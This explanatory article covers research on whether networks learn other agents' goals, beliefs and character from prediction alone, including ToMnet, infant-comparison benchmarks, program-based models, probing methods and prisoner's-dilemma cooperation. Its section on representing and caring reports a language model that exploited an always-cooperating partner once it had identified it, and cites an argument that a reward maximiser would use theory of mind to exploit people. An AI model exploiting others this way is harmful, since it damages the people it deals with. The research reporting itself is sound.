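# Learning representations of other agents' mental states, reward and power from prediction alone

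## What it means to learn about other agents from prediction alone

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend, and to predict their behaviour from it. Machine learning researchers ask whether an artificial system can acquire this ability without being told what a belief or a goal is. One proposal is that learning to predict is enough, because a network that has to predict another agent's next move will make fewer errors if its internal state tracks what causes that move. A separate question, which matters to AI safety researchers, is whether a system that has learned what others want will then help them.

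### Two agents at one food patch

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as an animal, a person or a program in a simulated world. For example, two agents might live beside the same patch of berries and choose each morning, at the same moment, whether to take a little or strip the patch. An agent's observation is what it perceives before choosing, such as how many berries hang on the bushes and what its neighbour did yesterday. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations so far into a choice, usually given as probabilities, where π(a | h) is the probability of action a given the history h. Its reward is the number it receives at one step, here the value of the day's food, and its return is the sum of its rewards over time. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, three days worth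 3 each give a return of 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13.

Some facts about the neighbour affect what it does but cannot be seen. It may be hungry, it may wrongly believe that another patch lies over the hill, or it may be a slow picker. We call such a fact a hidden attribute and write it as z. The neighbour's policy becomes π(a | h, z), so two neighbours that look alike can make different choices after the same history.

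### Prediction objectives and probes

The observer is the system that learns to predict the neighbour. A prediction objective is a training loss that rewards only accurate forecasts of observations, actions or rewards. For actions the usual loss is cross-entropy. The observer gives each possible action a probability and pays minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that then occurred. Averaged over T steps, the loss is

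L = −(1/T) Σ log p(aₜ | xₜ)

where xₜ is everything the observer has seen before the action aₜ. With natural logarithms, an observer that gave "take a little" a probability of 0.8 pays 0.22 if the neighbour does take a little and 1.61 if it strips the patch.

The loss formula contains no term for greed, but an observer that ignores greed has a higher loss. Suppose half of all neighbours are modest and take a little nine days in ten, while the other half are greedy and strip the patch nine days in ten. An observer that treats them all alike can do no better than predict fifty-fifty, for an average loss of 0.69. An observer that knows which type it faces averages 0.33. It can learn the type by watching. After one day of stripping, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the neighbour is greedy at 0.9, and after two such days at about 0.99. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss,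 so it pushes the network to track this probability internally. The vector of numbers in which a network holds such a summary is called an embedding. Training does not push the network to distinguish neighbours who always behave identically for different reasons, such as one who takes little because of a small appetite and one who does so out of regard for others.

Researchers test whether a network holds such a quantity by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the hidden attribute from the network's internal activity. Only the probe receives the labels. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) applied probes to an agent that cooked soup in a simulated kitchen with partners who differed in speed. The agent was a network with a memory vector that it updated at every step. The researchers averaged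 this vector over the steps so far and fitted a single linear layer to predict the partner's speed from the average, keeping a fifth of the data for testing. At the first step the probes did no better than a baseline fitted to random data, but their accuracy rose as the episode went on, as one would expect if the information came from the partner's behaviour. A good probe score shows that the network's activity contains the information in readable form, but showing that the network uses it requires other evidence.

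### Four ways to train without social labels

"No social supervision" can describe four quite different training regimes, and results from one do not carry over to another automatically.

In passive prediction, the observer watches other agents and forecasts their behavior but never acts. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduces ToMnet, a network that predicts how agents will move through small grid worlds without access to their rewards, policies or identities. Such an observer makes no choices that affect the agents it watches, so the question of whether it helps them does not yet arise.

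In joint prediction the observer is also a player, and one network forecasts its whole stream of experience. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, train a network on repeated games with a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λ_obs L_obs + λ_act L_action + λ_rew L_reward

The observation and action terms are cross-entropies, and the reward term is a squared error. The actions and rewards are the agent's own, but the observation records what both players did in the previous round, so the network must predict the other player's move to predict its next observation well. The same holds in more complex environments. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) gives the example of a partner about to drop an onion into a pot, where a correct prediction of the kitchen's next state has to include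 both the partner's action and the extra onion.

Weis and colleagues train their agent's network to predict, but the agent does not choose its actions by prediction alone. During play, it uses the network to simulate the game 15 rounds ahead and shifts probability towards the actions with the higher predicted return for itself. If it ends up cooperating, this self-interested step is part of the reason. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of such agents, which predict their own actions as well as their perceptions.

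An agent can also learn to predict its own reward, by training a reward model on only its own experience. A reward model is a function that predicts the reward in a given situation. The essay *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that if the embeddings of "I am hungry" and "my neighbour is hungry" lie close together, a reward model that generalises smoothly will rate both as bad, even though its training data contained no one else's reward. The agent would then have a motive as well as a prediction. The essay calls itself speculative, describes the effect as a misgeneralisation, and concedes that larger reward models may draw finer distinctions, which could mean telling the neighbour's hunger apart from the agent's own.

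Training on task reward alone, with no loss for modelling other agents, is a comparison case rather than a form of learning from prediction alone. One example is the cooking agent of Mon-Williams and colleagues. Its training included estimating its own future return, as is common in reinforcement learning, but not predicting its partner. A reward for delivered soup shaped its memory, and both cooks shared that reward, so their interests were not opposed.

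In this comparison, the need to act was enough by itself to make an agent store information about its partner's speed, but mostly when the agent could order the partner to prepare ingredients or to serve. When the researchers removed that control, the agent's memory held much less about the partner's speed, even less than the memory of an agent trained with only one partner. A pure forecaster, by contrast, is penalized for its errors about a partner whether or not it can influence that partner.

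### The prisoner's dilemma

Many of the arguments about cooperation rely on one game. At the berry patch, an agent cooperates by taking a little and defects by stripping the patch. The numbers below are the day's rewards, with the agent's own first and the neighbour's second.

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

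This is a prisoner's dilemma with the commonly used values 5, 3, 1 and 0, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces to Robert Axelrod's 1984 work. If the neighbour cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the neighbour defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore the best response to either move, meaning the policy that earns an agent the most given how the others behave. But if both agents defect, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would earn them an average of 2.5 each, which is still less than they would get by both cooperating.

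The best move can change when the game is repeated. Suppose the neighbour plays tit for tat, cooperating on the first day and then copying the other player's previous move, and each day the game continues with probability p. Cooperating every day earns an expected 3/(1 − p). Defecting every day earns 5 on the first day and 1 on each later day, which is worse than steady cooperation when p is above one half. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns an expected 5/(1 − p²), which is worse than steady cooperation when p is above two thirds. So when p is above two thirds, a wholly selfish agent does best by cooperating with this neighbour every day.

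### Representing, cooperating and caring

An agent can represent another's interests, cooperate because cooperation benefits it, or have a social preference, meaning that its own objective depends on how others fare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) treats understanding of others as one capability that cooperation may need, along with communication, commitment and institutions. The paper also notes that this understanding can hinder cooperation. In a dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, agents who are sufficiently sure of what each other knows about the length will reason backwards from the last round and defect from the start. Agents with a shallower understanding of each other's knowledge may keep cooperating.

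A language model can represent another agent without showing concern for it. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters play thirty rounds of the dilemma, with the payoffs above, against programs whose strategies it had to work out. One program always cooperated. In the game that the paper shows in full, the model cooperated with it for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. The model scored 136 points and its partner 21, whereas each would have scored 90 if both had always cooperated. The researchers also interrupted the model's written reasoning after every sentence to ask who it thought the opponent was and what it would play. In one round they examined closely, the model's answer settled on "always cooperates", and the probability of defection rose sharply within about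 five sentences. The model had inferred its partner's strategy, but it did not need to infer the partner's interests because the prompt listed the payoffs. The partner's loss did not stop it from defecting.

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* makes the same point in general terms, using AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward. The essay argues that AIXI should have an excellent theory of mind and would use it to exploit people more effectively.

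The same language model also cooperated for gain. When Das and Dube paired it with tit for tat, it tended to cooperate in the rounds where it identified that opponent correctly. It tended to defect when it mistook tit for tat for a program that always defects, a mistake that became more common as mutual defections accumulated. The model had the same instructions as with the previous opponent, but unlike that opponent, tit for tat could retaliate against a defection. The payoffs of the repeated game can explain this cooperation without any concern for the partner.

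The clearest examples of social preferences are those a designer writes down. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) gives each agent a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the others. The division is expressed as an angle, which is 0 degrees if all the reward goes to the agent, 45 if the shares are equal, and 90 if all of it goes to the others. The agent's objective combines its ordinary reward with a term based on the gap between the actual angle and the target.

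In the dilemma, such a term can remove the incentive to defect on a cooperator. If the target is 45 degrees and the penalty is w times the gap in radians, defecting on a cooperator yields 5 − 0.79w while cooperating still yields 3, so cooperating is better once w exceeds about 2.55. Against a defector the agent still defects, because being exploited is also an unequal outcome and is penalised too. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2026) likewise builds altruism and fairness into its agents' rewards, drawing on models from behavioural economics and social psychology. Designers also add terms for inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal rewards.

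An observer can't tell from mutual cooperation alone whether it comes from such a term or from fear of retaliation. Pairing the agent with a partner who always cooperates and never retaliates distinguishes the two, because an agent with a large w keeps cooperating while one that cooperates for gain has no reason to.

### A 2018 sketch of a social agent

*Hypothesis about how social stuff works and arises*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong by "the gears to ascension", was an early attempt to put these pieces together. It informally describes a layered program that is supposed to reproduce human social behaviour, but it reports no experiment. In the bottom layers, which are ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has built-in likes and dislikes, weighs bad experiences perhaps five times as much as good ones, and learns which situations and which other agents tend to lead to each.

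The next layer depends more visibly on the designer's choices. The agent keeps a retribution score for every other agent, which starts at zero, rises when the other does something hurtful, and falls once the other has been punished and has accepted the punishment. It also keeps a deservingness score, which represents its wish that things go well for the other. The post proposes implementing this by inferring others' preferences from a world model and mixing them "a little" into the agent's own. The agent tracks physical power with a pattern detector that the designer trains by hand on threatening and unthreatening examples. Powerful agents get more deservingness and less retribution, on the grounds that they could force this anyway.

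Only the top layer, which covers coalitions, reputations for honesty and shared views about who deserves punishment, is left to prediction. The author expects these to "naturally fall out" once the agent has a world model in which agents model other agents, but expresses some uncertainty.

In a later comment, the author reordered the design. The agent would first learn to predict the world without supervision, then acquire preferences, which could be about other agents' inferred mental states, and only then receive retribution and deservingness "on top". It would no longer need a hand-trained detector for power, because it would infer power from its representations of others, through something like predicting their unobserved attributes. At the patch, an observer that predicts who gives way to whom would have to encode something like strength, though whether that amounts to power depends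 on how one measures power. Concern for others is still built in, so even on the author's account, the sketch does not derive a social preference from prediction.

The author predicted that the post was wrong in important ways and, in the comments, called its neglect of simple learned associations a critical failure. The author also admitted confusion about deservingness, which might be a minimum level of reward that the agent tries to secure for others, with retribution as a penalty that overrides it. In a 2022 note, the author still considered the post a reasonable starting point, but wanted a new version centred on preventing dominance outside play and judged that the original had not gone nearly far enough in removing hierarchy and status. This criticism applies most directly to the rule, added by hand, that gave the powerful better treatment.

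## How a network that predicts behaviour comes to encode character, goals and false beliefs

A network that predicts a single agent can memorise that agent's habits. Memorising doesn't help a network that must predict thousands of agents after seeing only a few moves from each, so it has to infer from those moves what kind of agent each one is. For very simple agents, an exact formula gives the best possible inference, and researchers can compare a trained network against it.

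### The best forecast is an average over possible agents

On average, cross-entropy is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability of the next action given everything the observer has seen. When the agent has a hidden attribute z, that probability is

p(a | h) = Σ p(z | h) π(a | h, z)

where the sum runs over every value that z could take. Each possible kind of agent contributes its own forecast, weighted by how probable that kind is after the history h. A network might reach this answer without computing the weights one by one, but its internal state has to preserve whatever in the history changes the answer.

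In one example, agents on a grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay where they are. Each agent has its own fixed probabilities for these five actions and ignores its surroundings, so z is a list of five numbers that add up to 1. The lists come from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such lists. Its one parameter, α, sets how lopsided the lists tend to be. When α is 0.01, nearly every agent takes one action almost all the time, while most agents mix all five when α is 3.

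If the observer has watched n actions and k of them were "left", Bayes' rule gives the chance of "left" next time as

(k + α) / (n + 5α)

Before any observation, the predicted probability that the agent's next move is "left" is one fifth. After a single "left" it is (1 + α)/(1 + 5α), which is 0.96 for α = 0.01 and 0.25 for α = 3. One move therefore makes the forecast nearly certain in the population with α = 0.01 but barely changes it in the population with α = 3. After five moves, all "left", the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.40. The formula uses only the number of times the agent took each action, so an embedding that holds those counts is sufficient for the forecast.

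The prior matters as much as the evidence. Suppose an observer expects the lopsided population but meets agents from the mixed one. After seeing an agent choose "left" once, it gives each of the other four actions a probability of about 0.01, but the agent takes one of them three times in four, so the observer's expected loss is 3.50. The expected loss is 1.60 for an observer with the right prior and 1.61 for one that ignores the evidence and gives all five actions equal probability.

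### The three networks of ToMnet

Rabinowitz and colleagues built ToMnet to see whether a network could learn this kind of inference from examples. Earlier systems for inferring goals from behaviour mostly relied on a hand-written model of the agent, often one that plans rationally with some noise. ToMnet starts without such a model. It consists of three networks trained together.

The character network takes recordings of the agent's past episodes, each a sequence of grid states and actions. In most of the experiments, it turns each episode into a vector and adds the vectors to get the character embedding, which is supposed to hold what stays the same about the agent across episodes. The mental-state network takes the character embedding and the current episode so far, and produces a second embedding for things that change within an episode, such as what the agent has already seen.

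The prediction network takes both embeddings and the current state of the grid as input. It outputs the probability of each possible next action, the probability that the agent will consume each object before the episode ends, and a map of where the agent will spend its time, weighted towards the near future.

In each training exercise, the researchers draw an agent from the population, show the network some of the agent's past episodes, put the agent in a new maze and have the network make its forecasts. The loss compares these forecasts with what the agent then does, counting each forecast equally, and training adjusts the weights of all the networks to reduce the loss. Most versions of ToMnet were trained on two million batches of 16 such exercises. Over many agents, the weights come to encode what the population has in common and serve as the prior, while the embeddings encode what the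 past episodes reveal about the particular agent.

### Random agents and agents with goals

The first experiment was the five-action case above. For each value of α, the researchers drew 1,000 agents and showed ToMnet between zero and ten single moves from each. Its forecasts closely matched the exact Bayesian answer. When they restricted the character embedding to two numbers, agents fell into separate regions according to their most frequent action, as expected if the embedding summarises action counts. Each network forecast best on the kind of population it had trained on. A network trained on both the lopsided and the mixed populations adjusted its forecasts to fit whichever kind of agent it was shown.

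Rabinowitz and colleagues were not surprised by this result, since earlier theory on networks that learn to learn predicts it. The experiment is useful because the right answer is known, so researchers can check whether the network matches it.

The next agents pursued goals in 11 × 11 mazes, each containing four coloured objects. Consuming an object ended the episode. Each agent's rewards for the four objects came from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.01, so for nearly every agent only one object had a substantial reward. Each step carried a penalty of 0.01, and the agents planned the best route to the object they preferred. After observing one full episode of an agent's behaviour, ToMnet could predict that agent's first step in a new maze, the object it would consume and roughly the path it would take.

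In a harder version, the network was given only isolated moves from up to ten earlier mazes. Its forecasts improved with each additional move. With no past moves, it still predicted what any agent in the population would do, such as consuming the only object within reach. A two-number embedding was again readable, and this time it grouped agents by their favourite object, even when the network had to predict only the next action. The embedding therefore tracked a goal that had not been labelled, though a favourite object is much less than a full reward function, which choices generally leave ambiguous.

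A third version tested whether the network could tell a strong preference from laziness. The researchers raised the penalty for each step to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents, and these agents usually went to the closest object. When an agent had walked a long way to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek orange again from anywhere in a new maze. When an agent had walked a short way to a nearby green object, it might have preferred green or disliked walking, and ToMnet mostly predicted that it would again take something close by.

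### Trained agents and a readable embedding

Agents that follow a formula are easy to model, so Rabinowitz and colleagues next used neural networks trained by reinforcement learning as the agents. Each agent had to reach a subgoal and then a preferred object. There were three species of agent. One was blind and received only its own last action and reward, but had a memory. Another saw a 5 × 5 window around itself and had no memory. The third had both the window and a memory. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on 120 new ones.

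Both embeddings helped here. The loss on new agents' next action was 1.12 with neither embedding, 0.86 with the character embedding alone, 0.98 with the mental-state embedding alone, and 0.73 with both. When the researchers shuffled the character embeddings, so that the network predicted one agent's action from another agent's embedding, the loss rose to 1.69, which is worse than guessing evenly among the five actions. This shows that the network's predictions depend on the information in the character embeddings, which a good probe score would not show.

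The embedding was no longer easy to read, however. Squeezing it into two numbers made training go badly, and with eight numbers the researchers could not make out any structure. They solved this with an information bottleneck. Instead of a fixed vector, the character network now produced a bell curve for each of the eight numbers, and the training loss gained a term

β · D(q ‖ p)

where q is the curve the network produces, p is a standard bell curve that is the same for every agent, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q departs from p. The researchers raised β from 0 to 0.01 during training. A departure from p now costs something, so it pays only if it improves the forecasts by more than its cost.

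Four of the eight numbers went back to the standard curve and carried no information. Of the other four, two encoded the agent's species and two its preferred object. For blind agents, those last two also stayed at the standard curve, because a blind agent's movements do not reveal its preference. The embedding also split the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that explored by following walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right. The extra loss term contained no labels, but the designers had to add it, and without it the same information was much harder to find.

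### A false-belief test with moving objects

Psychologists test whether children understand false beliefs with the Sally-Anne test. The child watches someone leave an object in one place and someone else move it while the owner is not looking. The experimenter then asks the child where the owner thinks the object is. Infants and apes cannot answer this question well, so researchers watch where they look or whether they seem surprised. ToMnet could not answer it either, because it only output forecasts of behaviour, so Rabinowitz and colleagues likewise adapted the test so that it did not require an answer.

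Each time an agent stepped on the subgoal in the maze, the four other objects had a 10% chance of instantly changing places. The agents saw a 5 × 5 window, so they could detect changes up to two squares away. ToMnet's view covered the whole maze, including every swap. It was trained on 40 agents with sight and memory, then tested on 40 new ones, given four past episodes of each.

The researchers then staged a scenario in which an agent that prefers blue sees the blue object, walks away from it to reach the subgoal, and would normally turn back. They measured how much a swap lowered the probability of turning back, as a share of the probability without a swap. When the agent could see the swap, that probability fell sharply. When the swap happened out of sight, the agent's next step did not change, and it headed for a place where the object no longer was. ToMnet predicted both patterns, including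 in ordinary mazes where nobody had staged the swaps. It also predicted that agents would correct their course later.

ToMnet did not fully capture the sharp limit on what the real agents could see. In its forecasts, the effect of a swap faded gradually with distance, so swaps somewhat beyond that limit still had some influence.

In another version, ToMnet trained on agents with different fields of view and had to infer from past behaviour how far each one could see. Its predictions then differed between agents in the right direction. Most surprisingly, a network that had never seen a swap during training produced qualitatively the same pattern, so it cannot have learned the answer from examples of agents being fooled.

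The natural way to get these forecasts right is to rely on the maze as the agent last saw it, even when the observer can see that the maze has since changed. In that sense the network encodes the agent's false belief. But it has no output for where the agent thinks the object is, and Rabinowitz and colleagues concede that beliefs are hard to extract when they do not soon affect behaviour.

Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore built a further version of ToMnet that predicted agents' beliefs, using labels for training. They trained the agents to report, at each step, the probability that each object was on each of the 121 squares or absent. ToMnet learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements. At test time it saw only movements, but its training loss included a term for the reported beliefs, so it did not learn to predict them from behaviour alone. The reports also did not drive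 the agents' actions, though both came from the same memory. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubted that the method would scale, since people rarely get such direct access to what others believe.

### What the observer leaves out

ToMnet encoded only the differences that changed its predictions. The blind agents' missing preferences are one example. In the version with belief labels, the embedding also clearly separated blind agents from those with a 3 × 3 window, but hardly separated agents with 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 windows. Agents with the two larger windows behaved almost alike, so separating them would have improved the network's predictions very little. Similarly, a network need not distinguish the berry pickers' different motives for taking little, even if those motives would lead them to act very differently in a new situation.

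The network also learned the population it was trained on. The agents in its tests were new, but they came from the same families as the training agents and were placed in the same sort of maze. The observer saw the entire grid and every action without error, so it never had to work out what an agent knew that it did not, which is a large part of understanding other people. Each agent was also alone in its maze, so none had to model another agent.

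### Comparing networks with infants

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests whether such networks generalise beyond their training episodes, using a method from infant research. An observer first watches eight short videos in which a simple shape behaves consistently, for instance by always going to the same one of two objects. The observer then sees two endings, one that fits the shape's apparent goal and one that does not. Infants tend to look longer at an ending that surprises them. A network's surprise is measured as its largest prediction error during the video. The network scores a point if the unexpected ending gives the larger error, so guessing scores 50%.

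The design separates goals from habits. In the preference task, the agent's favourite object stays in roughly the same place during the first eight videos, and then the two objects trade places. An observer that has learned the goal expects the agent to take a new path to the same object, while one that has learned the path expects it to take the old path to the other object. Networks train on 28,000 background episodes that show the elements of the tasks separately: an agent walking to a lone object, choosing between two objects right beside it, being replaced by another agent, and using a key to remove a barrier.

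Three ToMnet-inspired networks learned the background tasks well but failed most of the test. On the preference task, the two with a recurrent memory scored 48.3% and 47.6%. In about 70% of trials, they predicted that the shape would go to the closer object, whatever it had chosen before. The third, without a recurrent memory, scored 26.3%, well below chance, because it had learned where the shape went instead of which object it chose. All three scored above 90% at predicting efficient paths, but the recurrent networks predicted efficient paths even for shapes that had wandered needlessly in all eight videos.

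Infants do not pass every task either. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the videos to 11-month-olds over video calls, with 47 to 49 infants per task in the main experiment. The infants looked longer when a shape switched to a new object and when an efficient shape took a needless detour, although the first effect was only just significant (p = 0.049). They did not seem to tie a preference to a particular agent, since a familiar shape that switched objects surprised them no more than a newcomer that chose the same object. It also made no difference to them whether the old goal had become unreachable. A high score on these last two tasks therefore means that a network's predictions match the expectations of the benchmark's designers better than they match the responses of the infants tested.

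Later networks did better, but unevenly. Hein and Diepold applied a video transformer, which compares frames directly with one another, and found a closer match to infants' intuitions (*Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*). Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023) introduced IRENE, a network that receives each frame as a graph of objects with their types, colours, shapes and positions, so it does not have to find the objects in the picture (*Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*).

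The model with by far the highest scores does not learn its theory of agents. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, specified by hand that each agent has stable preferences over objects, picks a goal according to them, rules out goals it cannot reach, and plans a path with some degree of efficiency. The probability of an action a in state s is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where Q is the action's expected future reward and β is the agent's efficiency. An agent moves at random when β = 0 and always takes the best route when β is very large. Preferences have a Dirichlet prior, as in the five-action example. With an even prior over two objects (α = 1), the probability that an agent would choose the same object a ninth time after choosing it eight times would be 9/10.

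| Task | Recurrent video network | Video transformer | IRENE | Hand-built Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers an object, not a place | 47.6 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 99.7 |
| Preferences belong to one agent | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 99.2 |
| Changes goal if the first is unreachable | 74.0 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 99.7 |
| Takes efficient paths | 99.2 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 94.9 |
| Inefficient agents may stay inefficient | 50.1 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 |
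| Fetches the key only when a barrier blocks the goal | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 | 99.7 |

The figures are percentages. No learned network in the table both recognises preferences and attributes them to the right agents. IRENE's results look odd at first, because it seems to match preferences to agents while failing to recognise preferences. One possible reason is that objects stay in roughly the same places in the familiar videos of the first task but move around in those of the second, so only the first task requires a network to separate an object's identity from its location.

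The comparison with the Bayesian model is not quite even. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measure surprise through changes in the inferred goal and efficiency, and they tuned how to combine these measures on synthetic data. Bortoletto and colleagues left the model out of their comparison because they considered that data too similar to the test. Even so, the gap is large, which suggests that the networks have difficulty learning the right assumptions. The background episodes are compatible with several rules, including some that ignore preferences whenever one object is closer, so a network can reach a low training loss without learning the rule a person would choose.

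### Other agents as programs

More recent work represents the observer's hypotheses as programs. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for a green light and then crossing. Its method, ROTE, gives a language model a record of what an agent has seen and done and asks it to write many short Python programs that could have produced the behaviour. ROTE then applies Bayes' rule to the programs. At every step, each program names one action, which gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share the remaining ε.

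With six actions and ε = 0.1, a program that predicts all three moves correctly has a likelihood of 0.9³ = 0.729. One that predicts only the first correctly has a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.00036, so it has almost no effect on the forecast. The forecast is again an average over possible agents, weighted by the evidence, but each agent is now a program that a person can read.

ROTE predicts only actions, with no separate output for goals or beliefs. Jha and colleagues compared it with a network trained to copy behaviour, a language model asked directly for the next action, and AutoToM, which uses a language model to propose beliefs and goals and then infers which of them best explain the agent's actions. They tested the methods in a grid where agents followed one of ten scripts, such as patrolling the walls or collecting green blocks, and in a household simulator where a language model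 controlled a robot. In the simulator, the observer had to predict which of 19 high-level tools the robot would use next. ROTE was more accurate than all three alternatives in both settings, by up to 50%.

The programs ROTE produced from 20 steps in one grid also predicted the agent's next ten moves in a different grid better than the other methods did, although less accurately than in the original grid. When people played the scripted roles in the first setting, ROTE predicted their next moves about as well as other people did. It was better than people on repetitive patterns and worse on goal-directed tasks such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

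Much of this comes from outside the observed behaviour. The language model had already learned from its training text what patrolling or tidying up looks like, and the prompt told it to assume an agent that switches between a few fixed states. That assumption did no harm with the scripted agents, but in the household simulator, forcing the programs into that form made the forecasts much worse.

### Separate places for desire and belief

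*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and gives beliefs and desires their own outputs. Its simulated pedestrians walk to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat or a classroom. Every place is open, but a walker may believe that up to five are closed. The model sees ten of the walker's past trips, five recent ones and the beginning of the current one. It uses these to estimate how much the walker likes each place and which places the walker thinks are open. It then predicts the destination using only these estimates and the current path.

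The hardest test used new walkers with patterns of false belief that were absent from training. With half the path visible, the model picked the right destination 38.0% of the time. A network given only the current path was right 27.5% of the time, and one also given the past trips 28.3%. A Bayesian planner given the rule walkers use to choose their paths was right 39.8% of the time. With the whole path visible, the model was much further behind the planner, with 55.9% correct compared with the planner's 94.2%.

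Unlike the original ToMnet, this model was trained on the true desires and beliefs of every walker, which the simulator supplied. Labels alone do not explain its advantage, since a network with the same labels but free access to the past trips scored only 28.8% at the halfway point. But because the model was trained on these labels, its result is not evidence that desires and beliefs emerge from prediction, and Doering and colleagues explicitly make no such claim. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) also use mental-state labels, provided by the game, to train a network to recognise a fellow cook's intentions, such as fetching an onion.

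Separate outputs let researchers edit one estimate and see how the prediction changes. With half the path visible, replacing a walker's estimated desires with a liking for another category of place raised the predicted probability of that category by 14 to 34 percentage points on average. Editing beliefs had much less effect. Marking the walker's actual destination as closed in the belief estimate lowered its predicted probability by only 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points. In the simulator, a walker never heads for a place it believes to be closed, so a faithful model would have lowered that probability to zero.

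The belief estimates were weak. Their score, which combines the share of closed places the model found with the share of its guesses that were right, peaked at 40.4% early in training and fell to 33.3% as the model got better at predicting destinations. Doering and colleagues also trained a version with no belief estimate, and it predicted destinations to within one percentage point of the full model. In this simulation, a network trained only to predict where people go would have gained almost nothing by working out what they believed.

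## Models of other minds found inside recurrent agents and language models

Doering and colleagues could read their model's belief estimates directly because they had built an output for them. Most networks have no such output. A network that plays a game or predicts text has only long vectors of internal activity, so a researcher who suspects that part of it represents someone's belief or skill has to find evidence.

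### Testing for a representation nobody trained for

Researchers usually start with a linear probe, which estimates the probability that the hidden attribute is present as σ(w·x + b). Here x is a vector of activity, w and b are the weights and constant that the researchers fit, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

A probe can find accidental patterns in a long vector, so researchers also fit the same probe to random vectors or shuffled labels to see how well it scores with no real information. These controls do not rule out that the information merely passed through the network from its input. At the berry patch, an agent that observes what its neighbour took yesterday will probably carry some trace of this in its memory. A probe could use the trace to predict whether the neighbour is greedy, even if the agent's choices never depend on it. A better control here is an untrained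 network with random weights, given the same observations.

Since even the best probe score shows only a correlation, researchers who want to know whether the network uses the information have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Suppose the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the part of the activity that seems to hold the attribute. There are several ways to change that part:

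| Intervention | New activity | Prediction if the network uses this part |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | x − UUᵀx | The behaviour that needs the attribute breaks down |
| Steering along a direction θ | x + αθ | The behaviour shifts more as α grows |
| Interchange with another input x′ | x − UUᵀx + UUᵀx′ | The network behaves as if the attribute had its value from the other input |

Interchange gives the most specific prediction. If the part represents how greedy the neighbour is, copying its activations from a run with a greedy neighbour into a run with a modest one should make the agent treat the modest neighbour as greedy and change nothing else.

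Interventions need controls as well. Removing activity along one direction can damage a network's performance in general, so researchers compare the effect with that of removing activity along random directions. A search over many directions can also find one that changes the network's answer when activity is pushed along it, even though the network does not normally use that direction. Researchers can check for this by removing the direction from an ordinary run, which should have little effect if the network does not use it.

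### Partner models in a cooking game

Mon-Williams and colleagues trained an agent to cook soup with a partner in five small kitchens in the game Overcooked-AI. The setup gave the agent a strong incentive to learn about its partner. Each partner could work on either of two subtasks, putting ingredients in the pot or serving the soup, and had to wait a fixed number of steps between actions on each subtask. The agent always waited two steps and had an extra action that set the partner's subtask.

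During training, the researchers drew the partner's two waiting times independently from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, which gives 36 kinds of partner. In the tests they drew them from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10, so 21 of the 25 possible combinations included a waiting time that was new to the agent. A faster agent learned a policy that ignored the partner's abilities, and a slower one struggled to learn a good policy.

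The agent had a recurrent memory of 128 numbers and trained for 15 million steps. It received rewards for delivered soup and, during the first 5 million steps, also for progress such as putting onions in the pot. The researchers trained it five times for each kitchen and kept the version with the highest return.

They compared it with three baselines. The first had no memory, so it could not accumulate evidence about a partner. The second had a memory but trained with only one partner. The third trained with the full range of partners but could not choose a partner's subtask, so the researchers switched the subtask halfway through to let the agent observe both speeds.

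With new partners, the full agent earned more reward than the memoryless and single-partner versions. It also assigned work better, so its partners spent more of their time on the subtask they were faster at. Among the three recurrent agents, probe scores were highest for the full agent and lowest for the one without control. These scores came from episodes with 46 different partners.

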